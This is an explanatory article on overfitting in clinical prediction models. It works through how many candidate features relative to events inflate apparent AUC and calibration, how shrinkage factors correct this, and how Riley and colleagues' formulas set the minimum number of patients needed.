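# Overfitting in clinical prediction models with many candidate features and limited patients

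## What overfitting is and how a prediction model's performance is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk from what doctors know about them (age, symptoms, blood tests, scan findings). The risk may be the chance that the patient has a disease now, or that an event such as death or relapse will happen within a stated time. Researchers build the model from the records of patients whose outcomes they know. Overfitting happens when the model picks up chance patterns in those records along with the real ones. *Overfitting and Optimism in Prediction Models* (Steyerberg, 2019) explains that an overfitted model fits the patients under study well, but its predictions do not hold for new ones. Overfitting is most likely when researchers try many patient characteristics on few patients.

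Chekroud (2018), in *T107. WHY VALIDATION MATTERS*, used data from five antipsychotic drug trials, with 1,511 patients in total, to predict whose symptom scores would fall by 25% within four weeks. The models used 125 features recorded at the start, including symptom scales, vital signs and blood tests. He measured performance by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of responders and the percentage of non-responders that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. When he fitted a separate model to each trial and tested it on the same patients, balanced accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 100%. When he fitted the model on half of a trial's patients and tested it on the other half, it ranged from 48% to 60.6%. Models fitted on one trial and applied to the other four averaged between 50.5% and 54.2%, little better than guessing.

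### From features to a risk

Some prediction models are very simple. One model for stroke patients uses only two features: age and the NIHSS, a bedside score of stroke severity on which higher is worse. It estimates the risk of death within 100 days by logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on the scale of log odds. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that number.) Sim, Teece and colleagues (2016), in *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, give the formula:

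log odds of death = −7.040 + 0.155 × NIHSS + 0.049 × age

For a 75-year-old with an NIHSS of 10, the sum is −7.040 + 1.55 + 3.675 = −1.815. The odds are e^−1.815, or about 0.163, and the risk is 0.163 / 1.163, which is 14%. With an NIHSS of 20 the same patient's risk would be 43%.

The weights 0.155 and 0.049 and the constant had to be estimated from the development data. Machine learning methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function and have far more values to estimate. They can also produce a risk for each patient, and the same performance measures apply.

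### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

The main performance measure reported is usually the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For yes/no outcomes it equals the c-statistic, and papers use both names. It is the chance that a random patient with the event (the outcome the model predicts) gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient at 40% has a higher predicted risk than all three survivors, and the patient at 15% has a higher predicted risk than two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A good value depends on the field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical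 prediction models (part 2)*, note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is harder.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimated risks were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer would appear not to need advanced surgery.

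Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should have the event. If 30 do, the model underestimates risk in that group. The simplest check compares the total number of events observed with the total predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues ran this check on ADNEX in 894 women, they found 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, although its AUC was 0.91.

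A model can predict the right total number of events and still get individual risks wrong. The calibration slope measures one common form of this error. Researchers fit a new logistic regression of the test patients' outcomes on a single feature, the log odds of the predicted risk. The slope is that feature's coefficient, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. For example, suppose the slope is 0.5 and the regression's constant is zero. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Halving the log odds means taking the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a corrected risk of 75%. In the same way, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 25%. The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC doesn't change.

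Overfitting tends to produce this error. Chance patterns push some patients' predicted risks up and others' down, and because those patterns don't hold in new patients, the predictions spread more widely than the real risks. The AUC in new patients usually falls too, but it can stay fairly high. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack that was developed on 2,188 patients with 135 deaths, all from one regional subset of a large trial. In the trial's other 38,642 patients, its AUC was 0.81 and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted, but the calibration slope was 0.72. Predicted risks up to 15% were about right, while those above 20% were too high. They argue that this might matter little in practice, because doctors would probably treat patients at high and very high risk the same way.

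Errors in predicted risk matter more near a treatment threshold, where they can change who is treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million British patients. The AUC was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the traditional high-risk cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The Framingham model, which overestimated risk, would select 206, so choosing a model by AUC alone would mean treating almost twice as many men for a slightly higher AUC.

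### Three results under similar names

A reported AUC of 0.85 could come from any of three different tests. Apparent performance is measured on the development data, which come from the patients used to build the model, including any used to choose features or settings. Internal validation estimates how the model would perform on other patients from the same population, either by holding some patients back or by making more efficient use of the development data. External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place, period or setting. In Chekroud's trials, the 74.6% to 100% was apparent performance, the 48% to 60.6% came from internal validation and the 50.5% to 54.2% came from external validation.

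Labels such as "validated" and "independent" are little help in judging a model's performance. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling a model "validated" merely because it has had a validation study, since the study may have gone badly, and to calling a randomly split-off test set "independent" when it comes from the same source as the rest of the data. External results are often missing. The 2026 review *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covered 110 models, and 109 had only development or internal results. The remaining model had AUCs of 0.590 and 0.523 in two external cohorts.

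Apparent calibration is a particularly unreliable measure of performance. *Baseline Neurological Severity and Early Imaging Findings Predict 3-Month Functional Outcome* (2026) points out that the apparent calibration slope of an ordinary logistic regression is exactly 1 by construction, so it carries no information. *Development and internal validation of a risk prediction model* (2026), on arm swelling after breast cancer surgery, reports an apparent slope of 1.000 that fell to 0.711 after internal validation, while the AUC remained high.

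Overfitting causes optimism, which is a model's apparent performance minus its performance on new patients from the same population. If a model has an AUC of 0.85 in its development data and 0.78 in a very large number of new patients of the same kind, the optimism is 0.07. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from CRASH-2, a trial with 20,207 patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They predicted death from four real features and ten noise variables. Fitted to all the patients, the model had an AUC of 0.815. They then drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 at each size, and refitted the model to each sample. In small samples the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average well above 0.815. In very large samples the excess almost vanished. If anything, the excess over 0.815 understates the optimism in small samples, because a model fitted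 to only 200 patients would have an AUC below 0.815 on new ones. Optimism describes the average, so the apparent AUC in a single small study can still be too low by chance.

A model's predictions can be wrong in a new cohort for reasons unrelated to overfitting. Sim and colleagues applied the two-feature stroke model to 8,003 patients in a trial of oxygen treatment. The AUC was 0.823 and the slope 0.975, so the ranking and the spread of the risks were fine, but the model predicted that 12.5% would die and 7.8% did. A formula with two weights has little room to overfit. Sim and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the trial did not admit moribund patients and stroke care had improved since the model was developed. In *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke*, Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2014) tested the model's companion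 equation, which predicts incomplete recovery, and four other models on 931 patients in Edinburgh. All five ranked patients moderately well, but the companion equation underestimated the risk of death or dependence.

It can be hard to tell from a poor external result which of the two problems is to blame. In a later analysis of schizophrenia trials, Chekroud and co-workers suspected that differences between the trials explained why their models failed in new ones. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, thought that the models might simply have had too many features. They drew both training and test patients at random from one pool of 18 trials, which took systematic differences between trials out of the comparison. Some models got 33 features, and others got the same 33 plus 104 or 184 columns of simulated noise. With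 the noise added, the average balanced accuracy of random forests fell from 0.61 to 0.53. For elastic net, a regression method that pulls coefficients towards zero, it fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Surplus features were therefore enough to explain the failure, though differences between trials may have played some part as well. The 2018 figures point the same way, since most of the drop had already happened between two halves of the same trial. (Some of it may reflect the smaller number of patients left for fitting.)

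### Why events matter more than patients

When an outcome is rare, a cohort holds less information than its size suggests. Fitting a model means comparing patients who had the event with those who did not, and the size of the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be.

The running example is a hypothetical cohort of 3,000 patients, of whom 300 had the event. About 30% of patients smoke, both among those who had the event and those who didn't, and researchers want to know whether smoking is more common among those who had it. The standard error of the difference in smoking rates is 2.8 percentage points. Adding another 2,700 patients without the event nearly doubles the cohort but reduces the standard error only to 2.7 points. Adding 300 patients with the event instead reduces it to 2.1.

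The researchers in this example also have 50 candidate parameters. A candidate feature is any patient characteristic they considered for the model at any stage, whether or not they kept it. A candidate parameter is one number they must estimate from the data, and a single feature can need several. The heart attack model has eight features but ten parameters, because one feature, a grading of heart function with four categories, needs three. Dividing the number of events by the number of candidate parameters gives a rough measure of how much data there is for each parameter. Older texts call this ratio events per variable.

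The example cohort has 300 events for 50 candidate parameters, or 6 events per parameter. At that ratio, a model fit without any safeguard against overfitting should perform noticeably better in its own 3,000 patients than in another 3,000 from the same population. The heart attack model had 13.5 events per parameter, if its developers considered only the parameters they kept, and its slope in other patients was still only 0.72. Some studies have far fewer events per candidate. *Physiological markers of low-altitude exercise load for predicting acute mountain sickness* (2026) had 51 events for 38 candidate features, or 1.34 per feature.

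## Why many candidate features inflate the measured performance

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much better a model will look in the example cohort, with its 300 events and 50 candidate parameters, than in new patients. Suppose first that each of 50 features needs one parameter and that none of them is related to the outcome. Any model built from them then has a true AUC of 0.50.

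### Fifty features of pure noise

Assume that the features are uncorrelated and roughly normally distributed, and measure each one in units of its own standard deviation (SD). One of them might be a blood test. Its average in the 300 patients with the event will differ slightly from its average in the 2,700 without, purely by chance. The variance of an average is 1 divided by the number of patients, so the squared gap between the two averages is typically

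1/300 + 1/2,700 = 0.0037

The typical gap is the square root of this, or 0.06 SD. That is tiny, but the model combines 50 such gaps. When effects are this small, logistic regression gives each feature a weight close to its gap. If the blood test happened to run higher in patients with the event, it gets a positive weight, and if lower, a negative one. Either way, it raises the predicted risks of patients who had the event relative to everyone else's, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling.

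Write g for a feature's gap and x for a patient's value of that feature. The patient's score is the sum of g × x over the 50 features. The average score in the two groups differs by the sum of g², and within each group the SD of the score is the square root of that same sum. Dividing the first by the second puts the groups √(sum of g²) SDs apart. The squared distance between them is therefore the sum of the squared gaps:

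50 × (1/300 + 1/2,700) = 0.185

The distance itself is 0.43 SD. To turn it into an AUC, pick one patient from each group at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of 0.43 and an SD of √2, because each patient contributes a variance of 1. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(0.43 / √2) = Φ(0.304) = 0.62

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) uses the same conversion between AUC and distance.

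Fifty useless features give an apparent AUC of about 0.62. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.66, which excludes 0.50. That interval accounts for chance variation in which patients are used to test a fixed model, but not for researchers having fitted the weights to those same patients.

If the cohort shrinks to 300 patients with 30 events and everything else stays the same, the squared distance becomes 50 × (1/30 + 1/270) = 1.85, and the apparent AUC becomes 0.83. In practice, the apparent AUC would be nearer 0.85, because the model must also estimate how the features vary and correlate, and in a small cohort those estimates pick up chance patterns too. In both cohorts, 90% of the squared distance comes from the smaller group, the patients with the event.

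### Adding real signal

Most real sets of candidates contain some useful features. Suppose the 50 features together could reach an AUC of 0.75 with ideal weights. Converting that AUC back to a distance gives 0.954 SD, or 0.910 when squared. The gaps in the development data are the true gaps plus the same chance errors as before, so the apparent squared distance is about 0.910 + 0.185 = 1.095, which gives an apparent AUC of 0.77.

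In new patients, the chance part of the weights no longer helps separate the groups but still adds random spread to the scores. The distance between the groups therefore falls to 0.910 / √1.095 = 0.869, and the AUC falls to 0.73.

The optimism is thus about 0.04, and about half of it is a real loss of performance. With the right weights, the features could have reached an AUC of 0.75, but errors in the estimated weights lowered it to 0.73. The rest, the difference between 0.75 and 0.77, never reflected any real ability to rank patients. A careful internal validation would bring the reported AUC down to 0.73 but would not improve the model. Recovering some of the lost performance takes more patients, fewer candidate features or a better fitting method.

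With 30 events instead of 300, the same formulas give an apparent AUC of 0.88 and an AUC of 0.65 in new patients. The smaller study would report a higher AUC than the larger one, even though its model performs worse in new patients.

All of these figures are approximations. Corbett (2001), in *Accuracy of Logistic Models and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, a doctoral thesis, worked out the inflation for logistic regression by a different route. In his simplest formula, the amount by which the apparent AUC exceeds the AUC in future patients is proportional to

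(number of parameters − 1) / (patients × event rate × (1 − event rate))

with a multiplier that depends on how widely the scores are spread. For the running example the fraction is 49/270, and the formula gives an optimism of about 0.047, against 0.040 from the calculation above. The "minus 1" has a simple explanation. If a model has only one feature, its weight can't change the order of the patients unless it has the wrong sign, so there is nothing to inflate.

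Corbett tried his correction on two medical datasets. The first came from a melanoma study of 872 people, about half of them cases, and the model had 14 parameters. Its apparent AUC was 0.737, which he estimated was 0.019 too high. The second dataset had 187 breast cancer patients, of whom 47 responded to surgery, and only four features. The correction lowered the AUC from 0.711 to about 0.681. That model had almost 12 events per parameter, so even a short list of features can inflate the AUC by 0.03 when the cohort is small. In the melanoma data, the excess was largest at low false positive rates, the part of the curve that usually matters most for a clinical test. *Overestimation of the receiver operating characteristic curve for logistic regression* (Copas, 2002), the journal version of this work, proposes a correction for the whole curve as well as for the area under it.

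### The shrinkage factor

Steyerberg uses hospital death rates to illustrate why overfitted predictions are too extreme. The highest and lowest observed rates are partly due to chance, so using each hospital's rate to predict outcomes for its next patients exaggerates the true differences between hospitals. A model's coefficients are exaggerated in the same way. Shrinkage counters this by pulling them towards zero, and a short formula estimates how much shrinkage a model needs.

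The formula uses the likelihood ratio chi-squared, which measures how much better the model fits the outcomes than one that gives every patient the same risk. (It is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods.) Divide each estimated coefficient by its standard error and call the result z. Each z is the sum of a true part, θ, and a chance error with mean 0 and variance 1. With uncorrelated features and modest effects, three steps lead to the formula:

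1. The chi-squared is roughly the sum of z². On average this equals the sum of θ² plus 1 for every parameter, because each squared error averages 1. For p parameters, noise therefore adds about p.
2. The calibration slope, which rescales the fitted scores to match the true ones, is roughly the sum of θ × z divided by the sum of z².
3. The top of that fraction averages the sum of θ², which by step 1 is the chi-squared minus p.

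Expected calibration slope ≈ (chi-squared − p) / chi-squared = 1 − p / chi-squared

Van Houwelingen and le Cessie proposed this heuristic shrinkage factor in 1990, and Copas published closely related results in 1983. In the noise example the chi-squared would be about 50, so the formula gives a slope of about 0, which is correct because those predictions should be ignored.

To apply it to the example with real signal, one needs the chi-squared. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, obtain it from the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much the model improves the fit:

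chi-squared = −n × ln(1 − R²)

Suppose the R² in new patients would be 0.07. This is better than it sounds, because the highest possible value is only about 0.48 when 10% of patients have the event, and 0.07 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.75. The real signal then adds −3,000 × ln(0.93) = 218 to the chi-squared in the development data, and noise adds about 50. The total should be around 270, which gives an apparent R² of about 0.086. The expected slope is 1 − 50/270 = 0.81, close to the 0.910/1.095 = 0.83 given by the normal approximation used for the AUC.

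What does a slope of 0.81 do to a patient with a predicted risk of 40%? The odds at 40% are 0.667, six times the odds at the average risk of 10%, which are 0.111. Shrinking the log of that ratio by 0.81 turns 6 into 6^0.81, or about 4.3. The corrected odds are 4.3 × 0.111 = 0.48, and the corrected risk is 32%. At the other end, a predicted risk of 2% becomes 2.7%. (This treats a prediction of exactly 10% as correct, which is only approximately true.)

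Researchers can build the correction into the model by shrinking its coefficients. Riley and colleagues describe a model for predicting death within a year of starting dialysis, which van Diepen and colleagues developed using data from 394 patients with diabetes, 84 of whom died. Van Diepen's group estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.903 by resampling the cohort and multiplied every coefficient by it. This reduced the smoking coefficient from 0.631 to 0.570 and its odds ratio from 1.88 to 1.77. They re-estimated the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matched the observed death rate.

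The formula gives a slope that is too close to 1 when a model separates patients very well. Pavlou and colleagues trace this error to differences in how much information each patient adds about the coefficients. That amount is proportional to risk × (1 − risk), which is 0.25 for a patient at 50% risk, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. The formula holds when these amounts are similar across patients, but a model that separates patients very well spreads their risks widely, which makes the amounts very unequal. Sample sizes calculated from the formula may need to increase by 20% at an AUC of 0.80, 50% at 0.85 and 100% at 0.90. At 0.75, as in the running example, the error should be small.

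The shrinkage factor is also an average over many possible cohorts. A particular cohort may need more or less shrinkage, and researchers cannot tell which from the formula.

### Choosing features by p-value

Few researchers would keep all 50 features. A common approach is to test each one and keep those with a p-value below 0.05. The final model may then have five or ten features, but counting only those as parameters understates the risk of overfitting, because the researchers used the same data to choose them.

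In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) calculated the effect of searching among candidate features in linear regression, using degrees of freedom to measure how strongly the fitted values follow the observed outcomes. If researchers fix the features in advance, the degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. For a continuous outcome, the expected squared error in new data exceeds the error in the development data by 2 × the noise variance × the degrees of freedom. This difference is called the optimism. In one simulation, Tibshirani had a computer pick the best subset of ten candidate features. When it kept slightly fewer than three features on average, the fit had about nine degrees of freedom.

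His formula for uncorrelated features applies only approximately to the 50 noise features, because the outcome here is yes or no. At a threshold of p < 0.05, 2.5 of them pass on average, and the fit uses about 14 degrees of freedom, 11.5 of them from the search. At p < 0.20, ten pass and the fit uses about 32. The strict threshold reduces the inflation, lowering the apparent AUC from 0.62 to about 0.56. But a paper that counted only the two or three surviving features would report at least 100 events per parameter for a model built entirely from noise. For the same reason, p in the shrinkage formula has to include every candidate.

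Searching for the best features adds degrees of freedom to a model, but some methods offset this increase. One is the lasso, a form of regression that drops some features and shrinks the coefficients of the rest. Tibshirani explains that its degrees of freedom equal the average number of features it keeps, because the shrinkage exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search.

Selection also distorts the coefficients of features that do matter. In the cohort with 30 events, a feature that raises the odds of the event by a factor of 1.20 per SD has a coefficient with a standard error of about 0.19. To reach p < 0.05, the estimated coefficient must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is roughly 0.38, or an odds ratio of 1.46. An estimate equal to the true value would not pass the test, so the feature enters the model only when chance has exaggerated its effect or, rarely,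 reversed it.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration is always present and that it grows as the chance of detecting the effect falls. Their formula gives the following values for the cohort with 300 events, where the standard error is about 0.06:

| True odds ratio per SD | Chance of reaching p < 0.05 | Average coefficient when significant, as a multiple of the true one |
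|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 1.13 | 52% | 1.4 |
| 1.20 | 85% | 1.09 |
| 1.28 | 98% | 1.01 |

With 30 events, the results for the feature with an odds ratio of 1.20 move from those in the third row to close to those in the first. The feature reaches significance about 16% of the time, and when it does, its estimated coefficient is on average 2.6 times its true value, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6.

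Selection thus inflates the coefficients of weak features but barely changes those of the strongest. *Selection of variables for multivariable models* reports the same pattern in clinical data. Selection kept age, smoking and blood pressure medication in nearly every resample of the cohort, and their coefficients had negligible bias. The coefficients of cholesterol ratio, glucose in urine and physical activity were highly biased whenever those features were selected. A single shrinkage factor can't fully correct this, because it shrinks the coefficients of age and physical activity by the same proportion.

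Screening features one at a time is common enough that van Zwet and Cator could collect 732 test results from 51 recent medical articles that did it. They call the practice statistically unsound and recommend shrinking the estimates. They show that suitable shrinkage removes the exaggeration that comes from focusing on large effects, provided that its assumptions about the likely size of effects are right.

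### When there are only a few patients per feature

In the cases so far, the estimated coefficients have scattered around their true values, and selection has exaggerated them. With enough features, logistic regression exaggerates coefficients even without selection.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 patients with 800 independent features that were strongly predictive as a group. About half the patients had the event, so there were roughly 2.5 events per feature. The estimated coefficients were on average about 1.5 times too large, although textbook theory says that estimates from a large sample should centre on the true values. A patient whose true risk was 82% would typically get a prediction of about 90% from this inflation alone.

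The software also understated the uncertainty in its estimates. For features with no effect, the coefficients had an SD of 4.75, while the classical formula gave 2.66. Of the p-values for these features, 10.8% fell below 0.05, so selecting features at that threshold would let in more than twice the expected share of features with no effect. The share below 0.0001 was 0.14%, almost 14 times what it should be.

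With many features and few patients, logistic regression tends to overestimate the size of its coefficients, whereas linear regression estimates become more variable but stay centred on the truth. The difference arises because log odds have no upper limit. When chance patterns let the model separate patients with and without the event better than the true coefficients would, larger coefficients improve the fit. If some combination of features separates the two groups perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, and no finite best estimate exists. When the features are pure noise and half the patients have the event, perfect separation occurs in large samples once there is more than one feature for every two patients. It occurs with fewer features when the real signal is stronger.

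Sur and Candès derived equations that predict the inflation of the coefficients from the ratio of features to patients and the overall strength of the signal. At ten patients per feature, with the same signal as before, the coefficients are too large by a factor of 1.17. When the random error is also included, the equations imply a calibration slope in new patients of very roughly 0.65 at ten patients per feature and 0.4 at five.

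The theory assumes independent, normally distributed features, though it also worked in simulations with features that took the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic variants do. A more serious limit is that it applies only when the groups are not perfectly separable. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* points out that separation is always possible in a finite dataset, so analysts have to deal with it.

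The running example has 60 patients per parameter and a weaker signal, so this kind of inflation should be minor. The version with 300 patients has only six per parameter, and few of those patients have events. The AUCs given earlier for that version, 0.88 apparent and 0.65 in new patients, probably overstate its performance.

### Trees, boosting and neural networks

More flexible methods can fit far more than 50 weights to the same 50 features.

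Each extra option a model can choose from is another chance for noise to look useful. A decision tree splits patients at a threshold, such as age above 67, and chooses both the feature and the threshold from the data. In a cohort of 3,000, a continuous feature offers up to 2,999 places to split. The tree then splits each branch again, often on another feature, which makes the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. This is called an interaction, and 50 features have 1,225 possible pairwise interactions. If all 50 features are noise, the strongest typically has a z-score of about 2.5. The strongest of the 1,225 interactions typically has a z-score of about 3.4, which would be convincing if it were the only one tested.

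Boosting builds small trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Once the trees have captured the real patterns, the remaining errors are noise, and further trees fit that noise. A neural network passes the features through a layer of intermediate units, each with its own set of weights. A network with one such layer has (p + 2) × H + 1 weights for p features and H units (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026, *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*), so 50 features and ten units require 521 weights.

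Counting all 521 parameters in full would be wrong, because developers usually restrain the weights during fitting and many of them overlap in what they do. Zhou and Landsittel compare several ways of measuring how many parameters a network effectively uses. One, a version of the noise example, is to generate outcomes unrelated to the features, fit the network many times and average the likelihood ratio chi-squared. For logistic regression with 50 features the average would be about 50, and any excess over that for a network reflects its greater flexibility. Another is to switch one patient's outcome from "no event" to "event", refit the model and measure how far that patient's predicted risk moves. Adding up these movements over all patients gives the generalised degrees of freedom. Zhou and Landsittel prefer this measure because it doesn't require the model to describe the data correctly.

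Degrees of freedom are harder to measure for random forests. Mentch and Zhou, in *Randomization as Regularization* (2019), expect a forest to use more of them as its trees grow deeper, even if the features stay the same. But *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom* (2016) reports estimates centred on zero for forests, which can't be right for a method that combines hundreds of trees. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) found that when each tree grows to full depth on all the patients, a single tree and a forest have the same degrees of freedom, although they don't predict equally well.

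For these methods, 6 events per candidate feature can mean far fewer than 6 per effective parameter, and no formula reliably gives the difference. Researchers can instead measure the optimism directly. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* did this for five techniques by comparing the apparent AUC with the AUC in separate patients at a range of sample sizes.

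## Counting candidate parameters and calculating how many patients are needed

The shrinkage formula predicts how much a model will overfit from the number of candidate parameters and the strength of the data. Researchers planning a study can instead choose how much overfitting to accept and solve the formula for the number of patients required. To do this, they first need an accurate count of the candidate parameters.

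### What to count

A yes/no feature such as diabetes takes one parameter. So does a measurement such as blood pressure, if the model assumes that every extra unit changes the log odds by the same amount. A feature with four categories takes three parameters, one for each category except the reference. A curved effect takes at least two. The number of parameters an interaction adds is the product of the numbers for the features involved. Letting a three-parameter age curve differ between men and women adds three parameters, and an interaction between two four-category features adds nine.

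The 50 candidate parameters in the running example could therefore come from only 35 features:

| Candidates | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no features, including sex | 18 | 18 |
| Measurements with a straight-line effect | 11 | 11 |
| Measurements with a three-parameter curve, including age | 4 | 12 |
| Features with four categories | 2 | 6 |
| Interaction between age and sex | none added | 3 |
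| Total | 35 | 50 |

Features that fail a screening test stay in the count, so p is still 50 even if the researchers keep only eight parameters. If they also try several cut-offs for a blood test and keep the one that works best, p should be higher, though it is hard to say by how much. They can leave out of the count any features they dropped without looking at the outcomes, perhaps because a test was too expensive or most patients had no result. Dropping a feature for those reasons can't exploit a chance link between it and the outcome.

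Cao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of acute postoperative protein depletion risk in colon cancer*, made the common mistake of counting only the features left after selection. They began with more than 60 features, removed some that were highly correlated with others and used an automatic search to select nine of the rest. Of their 812 patients, 596 had low albumin or low total protein in the week after surgery. The team divided these 596 events by the nine selected features and reported 66.2 events per predictor, well above the usual minimum of 10.

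Dividing by the nine selected features ignores the search that produced them. The calculation should also start from 216, not 596, because most of these patients had the event and the 216 who did not are the smaller group. Dividing 216 by the 60 candidates gives 3.6 patients per candidate. This slightly overstates the problem, because the correlation filter doesn't appear to have used the outcomes, but even 40 candidates would give only 5.4. The team also held back 30% of the patients for testing, which left about 151 patients without the event for choosing features and fitting the model. The final model's AUC was significantly lower in the held-back patients than in the training patients. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the large pool of features and the data-driven selection leave some risk of overfitting.

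### The rule of 10 events per variable

The minimum that researchers cite is at least 10 events for each variable, a rule usually traced to a 1996 simulation study of logistic regression by Peduzzi and colleagues. The rule is easy to remember and apply, and researchers have used it to justify sample sizes in many papers, protocols and grant applications. Riley, Ensor and colleagues admit in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that they used to do the same. They point out that the simulations of the 1990s mainly examined whether the coefficients were unbiased and precise, rather than whether the predicted risks were accurate.

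Later studies disagreed about how many events per variable are needed. In 2007 Vittinghoff and McCulloch found that five to nine could be enough and argued for relaxing the rule. Other researchers have recommended 15, 20 or 50. In 2016 van Smeden and colleagues argued that the rule had no rationale in logistic regression. In a later simulation study, they found that the average error in predicted risks depended mainly on three factors that the ratio of events to parameters doesn't fully capture: the number of candidate parameters, the total number of patients and the proportion who had the event.

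The shrinkage formula helps explain why the recommendations differ. The expected calibration slope is 1 − p / chi-squared, so a slope of 0.9 requires a chi-squared of 10 per candidate parameter. Noise contributes about 1 of the 10, and real signal has to contribute the other 9. In the running example, real signal adds 218 to the chi-squared over 300 events, or 0.73 per event, so reaching 9 takes about 12 events per parameter. Stronger features would add more signal per event and therefore require fewer events.

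The number of events needed per parameter also depends on the proportion of patients who have the event. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model with 20 candidate parameters and an expected Cox-Snell R² of 0.1, which needs 1,698 patients for a slope of 0.9. That is 8.5 events per parameter if 10% of patients have the event and 25.5 if 30% do. Each patient contributes the same amount to the chi-squared in both settings, but the second has three times as many events. An R² of 0.1 is also a weaker result when 30% have the event, because the highest possible value is then 0.71 instead of 0.48. In their two clinical examples, the minimum was 4.8 events per parameter for a model to diagnose Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, and 23 for a model to predict the return of blood clots in the veins.

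### From a target slope to a number of patients

To turn the shrinkage formula into a sample size formula, Riley and colleagues had to deal with the fact that it uses the apparent R², which is inflated and which nobody knows before the study. They replaced it with the R² expected in new patients, which is roughly the apparent R² multiplied by the shrinkage factor S. The apparent R² is then R²/S, and the chi-squared is −n × ln(1 − R²/S). Substituting this into S = 1 − p / chi-squared and solving for n gives

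n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

S is the target slope, usually 0.9, and R² is the value expected in new patients. For the running example, with 50 candidate parameters and an R² of 0.07,

n = 50 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.0778)) = 50 / 0.0081 ≈ 6,200

That is about twice the size of the cohort. By the same formula, 3,000 patients support only about 24 parameters (3,000 × 0.0081). The researchers would have to find another 3,200 patients or drop 26 parameters without looking at the outcomes.

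Riley and colleagues argue against accepting a slope of 0.8 and shrinking the coefficients afterwards, because researchers have to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset. This correction is least reliable in the studies that need it most, since the estimated shrinkage tends to be too small when a model looks excellent by chance.

The slope is one of three criteria in the 2019 paper, and the study needs enough patients to meet all of them. The second is that the apparent Nagelkerke R², which is the Cox-Snell R² divided by its highest possible value, should exceed the corrected one by no more than 0.05. The same formula gives the number of patients needed for this criterion, with S set to R² / (R² + 0.05 × the highest possible R²), or about 0.75 in the running example. The third is that the study should estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points.

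| Criterion | Patients needed in the running example |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration slope of at least 0.9 | about 6,200 |
| Apparent Nagelkerke R² at most 0.05 too high | about 2,000 |
| Overall risk known to within 5 points | 139 |

The 2020 guidance adds a fourth calculation, based on van Smeden and colleagues' simulations, for the average error in individual predicted risks. It applies only to models with up to 30 candidate parameters. With 30 parameters and 10% of patients having the event, about 760 patients would keep the average error to 5 percentage points. An error of that size is a loose target when the average risk is only 10%. Estimating the overall risk to within 5 points is also a loose target, because it would allow anything from 5% to 15%. With 3,000 patients, the margin of error for the overall risk would be about 1 point.

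The slope criterion usually requires the most patients, and its answer depends heavily on the R² that researchers assume:

| Expected R² | Patients needed for 50 parameters | Parameters that 3,000 patients support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 8,700 | 17 |
| 0.07 | about 6,200 | 24 |
| 0.10 | about 4,200 | 35 |

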